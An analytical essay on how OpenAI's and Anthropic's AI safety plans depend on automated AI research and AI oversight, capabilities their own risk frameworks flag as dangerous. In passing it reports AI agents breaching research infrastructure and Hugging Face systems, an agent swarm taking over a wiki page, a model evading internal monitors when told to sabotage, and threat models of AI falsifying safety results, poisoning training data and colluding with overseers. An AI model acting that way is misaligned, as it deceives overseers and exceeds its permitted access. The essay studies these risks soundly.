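# AI safety plans that depend on capabilities their own risk frameworks flag as dangerous

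## What does it mean for a safety plan to depend on a capability marked as dangerous?

The few companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish policies listing the abilities that would make their own models dangerous. Several of them also plan to use some of those abilities to make AI safe. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI that speeds up AI research as one of three tracked dangers, and requires the company to halt development at the highest level of that ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Yet in *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the company's top priority is an automated AI researcher that would help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching.

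The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found Pachocki's position circular. It may be, but judging that requires knowing how much the plan depends on the dangerous capability, and whether the developer acquires it before or after having the means to contain it.

### The if-then form

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities would be dangerous and what the developer will do when its models have them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first frameworks were voluntary, but California now requires large developers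 to write, publish and comply with one. OpenAI (2026) addresses the Californian and European rules in a separate document and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

At its core, a framework commits a developer that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will have certain protections in place or stop. The developer starts with a threat model, which is an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The developer then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt, and tests its models for signs that they are near it. Safeguards include security against theft, monitoring, alignment training, limits on use, and anything else that lowers the risk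 from a model.

The clearest example is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in template for developers whose models trail the best. Its entry for automated AI research sets conditions for any model that reaches the threshold. Before building such a model, the developer must have security strong enough to stop nation-state hackers from stealing it. Before anyone uses the model, even inside the company, the developer must publish a plan for keeping alignment techniques in step with capabilities. It must also have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use. The safety case must show, for example, that the model will not sabotage safety research. A developer that cannot meet these conditions must halt. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for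 frontier AI training* treats matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power as still an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity.

Actual frameworks are looser than the template. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release at its High level, and during development as well at its Critical level. Anthropic has moved some way from the simple conditional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. The policy now relies heavily on risk reports, which are public assessments of the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models that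 the company must publish every three to six months.

A threshold can affect what a developer does even when nobody is sure that a model has reached it. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said it was becoming harder to rule that out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

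### Why automated AI research is on the list

AI research automation means AI doing the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI. Six of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison treat it as a separate threat because of what it could lead to, although it doesn't harm people directly as biological weapons and cyberattacks do.

One danger is speed. People need time to find out what a new model can do, design protections against it and test them. If AI shortens the interval between model generations, this safety work may never catch up. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, call this adaptation lag and expect it to affect governments as well as developers. When they wrote, official testers in the United States and Britain examined models only before public release, so rapid gains in models that a company used in-house could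 have surprised the authorities.

Anthropic reasons that automated AI research alone could also speed up progress so much that every other threat in its policy, including weapons production, develops very quickly. Clymer and colleagues worry that a stolen model that can improve itself would become more dangerous after the theft, even if the thief had no talented research team.

A model that writes training code, generates training data and runs safety tests has the means to shape its successor. Anthropic warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate both the training of later systems and the evidence about their safety. Clymer and colleagues describe how an AI could plant dangerous goals in synthetic training data, falsify the results of a safety experiment, insert bugs into the code, or fail to report harmful behavior when grading another model.

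Sabotage of this kind requires an AI whose goals conflict with its developers', or someone inside the company who directs the AI to do it. Speed is dangerous even if every model is obedient and no insider misuses one. But sabotage is the more awkward problem for safety plans, because the AI that does the safety research has the opportunity to carry it out.

In 2025, Clymer and colleagues were highly uncertain whether AI-driven research would produce rapid improvement. The prospect has since come closer. Anthropic said in a November 10, 2026 securities filing that it had met its own threshold for a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) explained in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current models. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks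 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, though the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### The flagged capabilities that safety plans use

A flagged capability is one that a developer's own framework treats as dangerous. The most obvious example in safety plans is autonomous research. Automated alignment research, in which AI does the research meant to make AI safe, requires much the same skills as other AI research, such as writing code, running experiments, and interpreting results. OpenAI makes this overlap explicit in *Research acceleration* (2026), writing that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

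In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop better ones, with little human input. Pachocki wants developers to steer this process so that it also produces new alignment methods and safety cases for each more capable generation. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned systems.

AI systems are already used daily to monitor, grade or assess other AI systems, a practice called AI oversight of AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or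 attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by people or models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section for its model Claude's review of a risk assessment.

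The label "flagged" fits oversight less well than it fits research. OpenAI lists undermining safeguards, for instance by "colluding with oversight models," among the abilities it is still studying, but it does not track skill at oversight itself as a danger. The two abilities are hard to separate, though, because an overseer has to understand how a clever model might hide a bad action, and a model that understands this is better able to hide one.

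### Three grades of dependence

In the strongest form of dependence, the plan fails without the capability. Pachocki comes close to describing such a case. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, or how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. A safety plan that required such a theory would fail without that AI.

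At the middle grade, the plan works without the capability, but more slowly. OpenAI's more cautious statement that automated research "could help us solve alignment" belongs here, because people already do alignment research and AI would add to their work.

A plan depends on a capability most weakly when the developer expects to use it but does not need it. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, a program that pays people to report such flaws. It guessed that the method would involve a lot of automation and, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, finished in October with an automated system. But the goal only specified a level of performance, so a large and skilled enough team of people would also have met it.

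The same plan can move between grades depending on how much time is available. Pachocki's claim includes the word "soon", which sets a deadline. Given fifty years, people might work out a theory of generalization without AI, and the plan would then need AI only for speed. Conversely, if dangerous systems are on their way, a plan that would only be slower without AI may finish too late and so fail. Similar reasoning seems to be behind OpenAI's expectation that models will soon drive most of its security work. Human defenders can do much of that work today, but the company regards it as crucial that safeguards grow along with the models.

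How much of the ability a plan needs also matters. OpenAI reports that it already has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A plan that could succeed with automated interns uses the kind of ability the framework flags, though perhaps not at the level where the framework calls for a halt.

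### Using a capability and being ready for it

People often confuse whether a plan uses a flagged capability with whether the safeguards for that capability exist before it does. Under METR's template, a developer may use AI that automates research, for safety work or for anything else, provided that the security, the alignment plan and the safety case come first. That developer uses a flagged capability without breaking its own rules. A second developer might automate everything except its safety research, to get better products sooner, with none of the safeguards ready. Its safety plan uses no flagged capability, but it is in more danger than the first developer. Showing that a plan uses dangerous AI is therefore not enough to show that the plan is flawed.

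OpenAI's recent experience in cybersecurity illustrates the difference. Pachocki reasonably argues that defenders need the best available models to secure critical systems while there is still time, but OpenAI was not fully ready. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service that it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. On August 7, preliminary evidence emerged that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still moving paused work into more secure environments on August 18, and the formal designation followed on September 1 in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Some of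 the safeguards therefore came after the capability, and pauses covered part of the gap. The framework prescribes pausing in that situation, but this depends on the developer noticing the need, which OpenAI first did because of a security breach.

A safety plan may rely on AI to build the safeguards for a dangerous capability. The plan would be circular if only AI that had already crossed a capability threshold could build the safeguards required at that threshold. Using less capable AI may avoid this problem. Clymer and colleagues want very strong security in place before AI can rapidly improve itself, and they suggest AI assistance as one way to build it. They also warn developers not to let AI assess the evidence of safety without a compelling reason to trust that AI. They estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. In September 2026, OpenAI restated its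 target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which was then eighteen months away.

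## How does OpenAI's plan depend on an automated AI researcher?

OpenAI's first plan to hand alignment research to AI dates from July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The main alignment methods of the time relied on people judging what a model did, and people would be poor judges of systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on large amounts of computing power to work out how to align more capable systems. OpenAI gave the project four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the company had prioritized products over safety. Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

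Five months into the Superalignment project, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model Critical, the highest level of risk, if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to get the same result with half the computing power. OpenAI feared that such a model could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway form of recursive self-improvement. The framework also listed the Superalignment team among those that would recommend protections.

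The 2023 framework left some room for the Superalignment plan. OpenAI would score each model's risk before and after adding protections, and stop developing any model that still scored Critical with them. But it added that this rule "should not preclude safety-enhancing development." OpenAI did not define that term, but the exemption seems to cover work on making a Critical model safe, and perhaps work that uses the model to study alignment.

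### The self-improvement thresholds in version 2

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, made self-improvement its own category with two thresholds. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two signs is enough. The early sign is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The late sign is a period of several months in which a generational improvement in models, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. At four weeks per generation, a developer that waited several months to confirm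 the pace would build several new generations in the meantime.

The bar for a Critical rating seems to have risen since 2023. An agent that did AI research unaided and doubled computing efficiency would have been Critical under the first framework. To be Critical under version 2, an agent has to be superhuman or speed up progress about fivefold.

The only safeguard OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement at High is security that meets the framework's High standard, which includes strict limits on who can access the model and regular checks by outside auditors. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The self-improvement entry has no such requirement, which is odd because an AI that speeds up OpenAI's research does its work inside the company. Another clause may fill part of the gap. It lists a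 report on safeguards against misalignment as a "potential response" when a model that can act alone over long periods reaches High in any category. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal use, but objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

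Taken alone, the promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level would let OpenAI resume work once it had specified adequate safeguards, even if they weren't yet in place. A stricter clause requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. But the framework gives examples of safeguards only up to the High level, so readers can't tell what would end a halt.

Version 2 also has no exemption for safety-enhancing development. Read literally, it would stop further development of a Critical model even if the aim was to make the model safer. It leaves open whether OpenAI could keep using such a model for alignment research without developing it further, and the company's plan may come to depend on the answer.

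OpenAI's leadership would decide. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. To do so, it would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

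Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force, although OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical in any category. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on August 18, 2026. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity two weeks later, it used version 2's definition. On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks every frontier reinforcement learning run should require. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

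It is also unclear who now does the framework's daily work. The 2023 version assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to test models and forecast risks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI set out its current plan in two posts on September 6, 2026. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal, announced the previous fall, of an automated research intern. The intern's tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment, so that each improvement could help with the next. *Building standards for the next phase of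 AI*, published later that month, again put this researcher first among OpenAI's goals, along with "iterating with it on the alignment problem."

Superalignment was supposed to produce an automated alignment researcher. The new plan is for a general AI researcher that can do alignment research but could also be used to make models more capable. OpenAI's management will decide how much of its work goes to alignment, and OpenAI has not committed to any particular share in the post.

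OpenAI did not say in either September post which self-improvement level the intern has reached or the researcher would reach. The intern sounds like High, which describes an assistant for every researcher, though the assistant must be as useful as a good mid-career engineer to qualify. The automated researcher could well be Critical. Human supervision would not keep it below that threshold, because the early sign is an agent with superhuman research ability and the late sign depends on how fast models improve.

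To show how far automation has come, OpenAI published data on how much its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Before June 2026, agents across the research organization ran for less time than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

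These numbers measure effort, which may not produce results. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

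Agents seem to be affecting researchers' daily work at OpenAI. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, although they also had more computing power. An internal channel for technical help became less active, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. But OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures. As agents take over the easier steps, researchers spend more of their time on the steps agents cannot do, and those steps limit overall progress. Computing power may also limit it.

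All this fits an intern better than an independent researcher. It does not show whether OpenAI has crossed the High threshold, which depends on how much AI increases what researchers accomplish. Agent-hours are a poor measure of that increase.

The plan's largest gap is that it has no known safe route to full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities. It hopes to use automated research for alignment and defense, but says this does not necessarily justify rapid self-improvement. It promises to slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as it did with some training in summer 2026.

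Outsiders can check that promise only if they know what is happening inside the company. OpenAI says it will keep publishing measures of its progress toward self-improvement and that the law should require developers to do so. Two days after the post, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page. Voluntary disclosure may therefore omit important information.

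### The argument of *An Alien Mind*

The second post, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, explains why he wants to build stronger models and also wants the industry to slow down. He starts from the view that AI progress comes mainly from computing power. Developers repeat a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, which produces a system whose overall behavior nobody can fully describe. Pachocki expects jumps in capability in the next few years at least as large as the recent ones, with AI doing more and more of the work, and he worries that nobody is prepared.

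Pachocki then argues that current alignment methods may fail on such systems. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do the task it was given) from value alignment (whether it holds to principles such as honesty when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new). He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run because smarter systems will encounter situations less and less like their training.

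Developers try to instill values in two main ways. One is to reward a model during reinforcement learning for following a written specification, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but it may not carry over to situations the training did not cover. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki notes that the agents followed a rule against tricking people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The other way is to build on good examples in the text a model first learns from. Later, hard training on difficult goals can teach the model to adjust its good-sounding thoughts to fit whatever achieves the goal.

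OpenAI has no theory that predicts how a model will behave, so it has to test and monitor its models. Its main approach has been to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. This gives him reason to want better alignment research soon and to doubt that OpenAI can safely keep scaling in the meantime.

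Pachocki sees defense as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Critical systems urgently need to be secured against AI hackers, and he expects that defenders will later face agents that pursue their own objectives and bargain with, trick or blackmail people. AI could also help someone engineer a pathogen. He wants powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

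This argument depends largely on the defender being aligned. A defender with access to critical infrastructure would be dangerous if its goals were wrong, so the argument supports building stronger models only as far as developers can align them or contain their mistakes. Pachocki seems to accept this, since he warns against using defense as an excuse for recklessness.

Pachocki's reason for automating AI research in particular is more about competition. He believes a company can't stay at the frontier without it, just as OpenAI earlier concluded it couldn't stay there without much more computing power. He says that greatly accelerating research in the short term may not be right for the field as a whole. Someone who doubts that OpenAI needs to be at the frontier would have little reason to accept this part of his case.

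Pachocki also doubts that developers can make much progress on alignment without advancing capabilities, saying the two have been closely intertwined in the past. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, was both an alignment method and the key to early AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with models that reason in words. These examples are good evidence that capability research has produced useful safety methods, but weaker evidence that the next methods need a more capable model than those available now. Further progress is already making chain-of-thought monitoring less dependable.

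Pachocki argues for slowing down because he believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety bars, and he wants commitments such as the Preparedness Framework to become widely mandated conditions for continued development. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these conditions. OpenAI would also hold off on further scaling on its own when necessary.

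Pachocki proposes that developers steer automated research toward alignment, and slow down together when the evidence of safety falls short. He considers this combination the best way forward he can currently see.

The combination works better if many developers slow down than if only OpenAI does. A general slowdown would also hold back the models attackers use, so defenders would have less to catch up with. If OpenAI slowed alone, others could keep building more dangerous systems, which would increase the pressure to build stronger defensive models. This is probably why Pachocki emphasizes shared rules and international coordination so much, since OpenAI can't bring them about by itself.

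### Defense by AI in cybersecurity

OpenAI has already had to deal with a similar conflict in cybersecurity, where it has reached the Critical level. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

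Defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, and whoever finds them first has the advantage. For this reason, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argued that models like Astra should help defenders before attackers catch up. OpenAI expects to hand security work to models, including defense against other models, and is investing in models that continuously attack its own research environment to find weak points. Astra is also the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

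Astra is also the only evidence so far of how OpenAI handles a Critical model. Version 2 calls for the same halt in cybersecurity as in self-improvement. In practice, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It began releasing the model two days after confirming that it was Critical, having concluded that its safeguards were sufficient.

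Some of the safeguards that made this possible would be of little use for an automated researcher. OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. In a test of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Measures like these keep a capability away from outsiders who might misuse it. But the main user of an automated AI researcher would be OpenAI itself, which would want the system to do what the framework flags.

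Safeguards against misalignment matter more for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI lists several claims that could show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, which could hardly be true of an automated researcher. OpenAI could still rely on the model's values, its obedience to instructions, oversight by people and other AI, or limits on what the model can access. But an AI researcher that trains models needs access to code and computing power, and oversight has become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

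The table below matches the parts of OpenAI's plan to the thresholds in version 2. Where OpenAI has not stated a level, the match is an inference from its definitions.

| Part of the plan | Threshold it touches | What version 2 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern, declared reached in September 2026 | Probably High self-improvement | Security at the High standard |
| Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Critical self-improvement if it is superhuman at research, or if it speeds up progress fivefold for several months; otherwise probably High | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and sufficient protection during development |
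| Alignment research by the automated researcher | The same level as the researcher itself, whatever it works on | The same, with no exemption for safety work |
| Full recursive self-improvement with people still involved | Critical self-improvement | The same halt and protection during development |
| AI that finds flaws and defends computer systems | High or Critical cybersecurity; Astra is Critical | At High, security and safeguards against misuse and misalignment; at Critical, also a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
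| AI that monitors other AI | No tracked threshold, though OpenAI studies models' ability to undermine safeguards | If a monitored model is High or Critical in any category, safeguards that withstand any such ability OpenAI finds in it |
| Slowdowns and shared safety bars | None | No added safeguards |

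## How does Anthropic's plan depend on AI that does research and checks other AI?

Anthropic's published plans are vaguer about automated research than those of OpenAI, which has set a date for its automated researcher. They give more detail about AI that monitors, tests and investigates other AI. Still, people at Anthropic have expected for years that AI would do much of the safety research.

Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic and named automated alignment research as one of his new team's subjects. In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, his own best guess at what the company or a similar developer would need to do. In the first phase, preparation, researchers learn to make the coming generation of models safe enough to use. In the second phase, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework," models are good enough to do much of the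 research needed to make later, superhuman systems safe.

Bowman expected those homework models to be well inside the fourth of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, where the company would need much stronger protections than it had in 2024. He also thought that, within the limits of the company's safety policy, staying close to the frontier was perhaps the top priority during preparation, because a developer without frontier models would lose most of its chance to contribute. On this view, Anthropic would deliberately build and use the dangerous capability, and the policy's promise that safeguards would come first was supposed to make this acceptable.

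### The two levels of 2025

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold into two levels, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), released six weeks later, kept both.

A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would then need enough security to protect the model from non-state thieves. It would also have to write an "affirmative case," a kind of safety case that identifies the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how they have been reduced to an acceptable level. A model reached the upper level, AI R&D-5, if it could speed up AI progress so much that two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate would take one year. At that level, Anthropic would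 need at least enough security to stop state-level thieves, and it expected to require an affirmative case as well.

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic worried mostly about an AI carrying out sabotage from inside, and much less about theft. It gave this as one reason for leaving sophisticated insiders out of the security standard in version 2.2.

If Anthropic could not show that these safeguards were adequate, it would restrict both the use of the model and further scaling. If it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

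Under these rules, Anthropic could have used an AI researcher for alignment work if it had met the security standard and written the case. People could plausibly have done both without help from a model at AI R&D-4, so the plan was not circular at that level. AI R&D-5 is harder to judge because Anthropic suspected that even protection against state-level thieves would not be enough, and it had not worked out what would be.

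### The rewrite of February 2026

In its February 10, 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic complained that ruling out the lower level took assessments "more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which has no threshold for the entry-level researcher.

The old policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new one lists the company's plans in one column and its more demanding recommendations for the industry in another. It also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, describes these as public goals that the company will grade itself on, "not hard commitments."

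The columns differ greatly on automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that threshold make a strong argument that nobody, including the best-resourced states and malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive, will become much more able to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The developer should also argue that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself plans to carry out security research, monitoring, alignment assessments and tests of its safeguards, and to publish the results. It could do all of this and still not know whether its models were safe enough, whereas a developer following the recommendations would have to stop if it couldn't make its argument.

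The AI commentator Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, was more favorable. GovAI liked the Roadmap and the risk reports, although both still depend largely on the company's own account of itself. It worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep.

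Anthropic replies by again citing the danger of pausing alone, and adds that a careful developer that did so would also lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. In April it also clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

The old promise was weaker than some readers seem to have believed. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without similar protections. In that case, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. Under the new policy, the company can lower its safeguards without such a trigger. Its strictest remaining promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations, for instance when it is clearly ahead.

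The reply about competition may be right, but it still leaves a gap in the plan Bowman described. Anthropic used to say it would have adequate safeguards before it used AI that could automate research. It now says it will do a good deal of safety work by then and report honestly on the remaining risk.

### When research counts as automated

Version 3.4 has two tests for automated AI research, and meeting either is enough.

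To meet the replacement test, Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is a much higher bar than doing one junior researcher's job. According to Zinner, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, says the model does not seem close to meeting it.

The other test, on the pace of progress, requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

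Anthropic added that last condition in July, after considering what would happen if AI greatly sped up research while other sources of progress disappeared. If a chip shortage slowed progress as much as AI sped it up, the overall pace would stay the same. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed in that case, because it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize."

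Under this definition, AI could therefore be doing most of the research at Anthropic, with the opportunities for sabotage that would give it, and meet neither test. Such a system would have met the AI R&D-4 threshold in the 2025 policy. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, but version 3.4 contains none.

The pace test is the one Anthropic declared met in its November 10 filing, on the basis of an expectation. In the Mythos 5.2 documentation, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says that model has not met the threshold, though the company is unsure. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, because the documentation concerns a single model while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. An expectation is a sensible trigger for safeguards that take months to build, but Anthropic did not name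 the models it had in mind or give a date, and said it was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding.

### AI in the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The determination came sooner than the Roadmap had anticipated. In the Roadmap, Anthropic considered it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027," and expected to have met most of its safety goals by then. The table lists the main measures the company had planned for that point, what AI does in each, and how far Anthropic had got by October 19, 2026, three weeks before the filing.

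| Measure | What AI does | State on October 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Central records of all critical AI development | Searches the records for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Investigations of people who misuse Claude | Investigates possible cyberattacks with little or no human involvement | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Attacks on Anthropic's own safeguards against biological weapons | Finds ways around the safeguards | Finished on October 6 |
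| Alignment assessments | Carries out an automated assessment of how well a model follows Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how it should behave | In use, but Anthropic has retired the goal that covered it |
| Experimental security projects | No stated role | Two prototypes built; Anthropic considers the goals broadly achieved |

The filing refers to future models, so Anthropic may still finish the remaining work before those models exist, but it has not shown that it will.

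The first measure, which the company calls "eyes on everything," is the clearest case of using AI to deal with a danger that AI creates. Anthropic told investors that as Claude does more of the company's research, the company may lose sight of some processes, which could become hard for any group of people to understand and control. Its answer is to have AI read the records. People could check samples, but a company whose agents work around the clock would struggle to find enough people to read everything. By the grades of dependence set out earlier, this plan may be one that fails without AI.

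The best evidence that the approach can work comes from automated attacks on Anthropic's own safeguards. The company compared an automated system with people who had tried to get dangerous answers past its classifiers, the AI filters that block requests about biological weapons. Across 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the contests for people had run for weeks or months. The task suits automation because a tester can see whether the filter has let a dangerous answer through. Signs that a model is hiding its goals are much harder to verify. The system is also dangerous, because anyone who stole it could use it to defeat the safeguards it was built to improve.

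The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic had planned to review the data and rewards used in the later stages of training for anything at odds with the constitution. It ran the check on a representative sample, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A later run also found nothing. The data may have been clean, or the check may have been one that could not detect the problems. Anthropic could test this by planting faults and counting how many the check catches. It tested its broader alignment arguments in a similar way, using models deliberately trained to have flaws, but less extensively than it had intended. It has retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective.

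The public Roadmap has no goal for automating alignment research. Anthropic's clearest official statement that it expects this automation is a warning in version 3.4. Anthropic writes that by the time AI has automated research, AI systems may be doing much of the work behind a developer's risk assessments, and might also be very good at deception and at obscuring evidence. It says anyone assessing AI risk should then consider carefully whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

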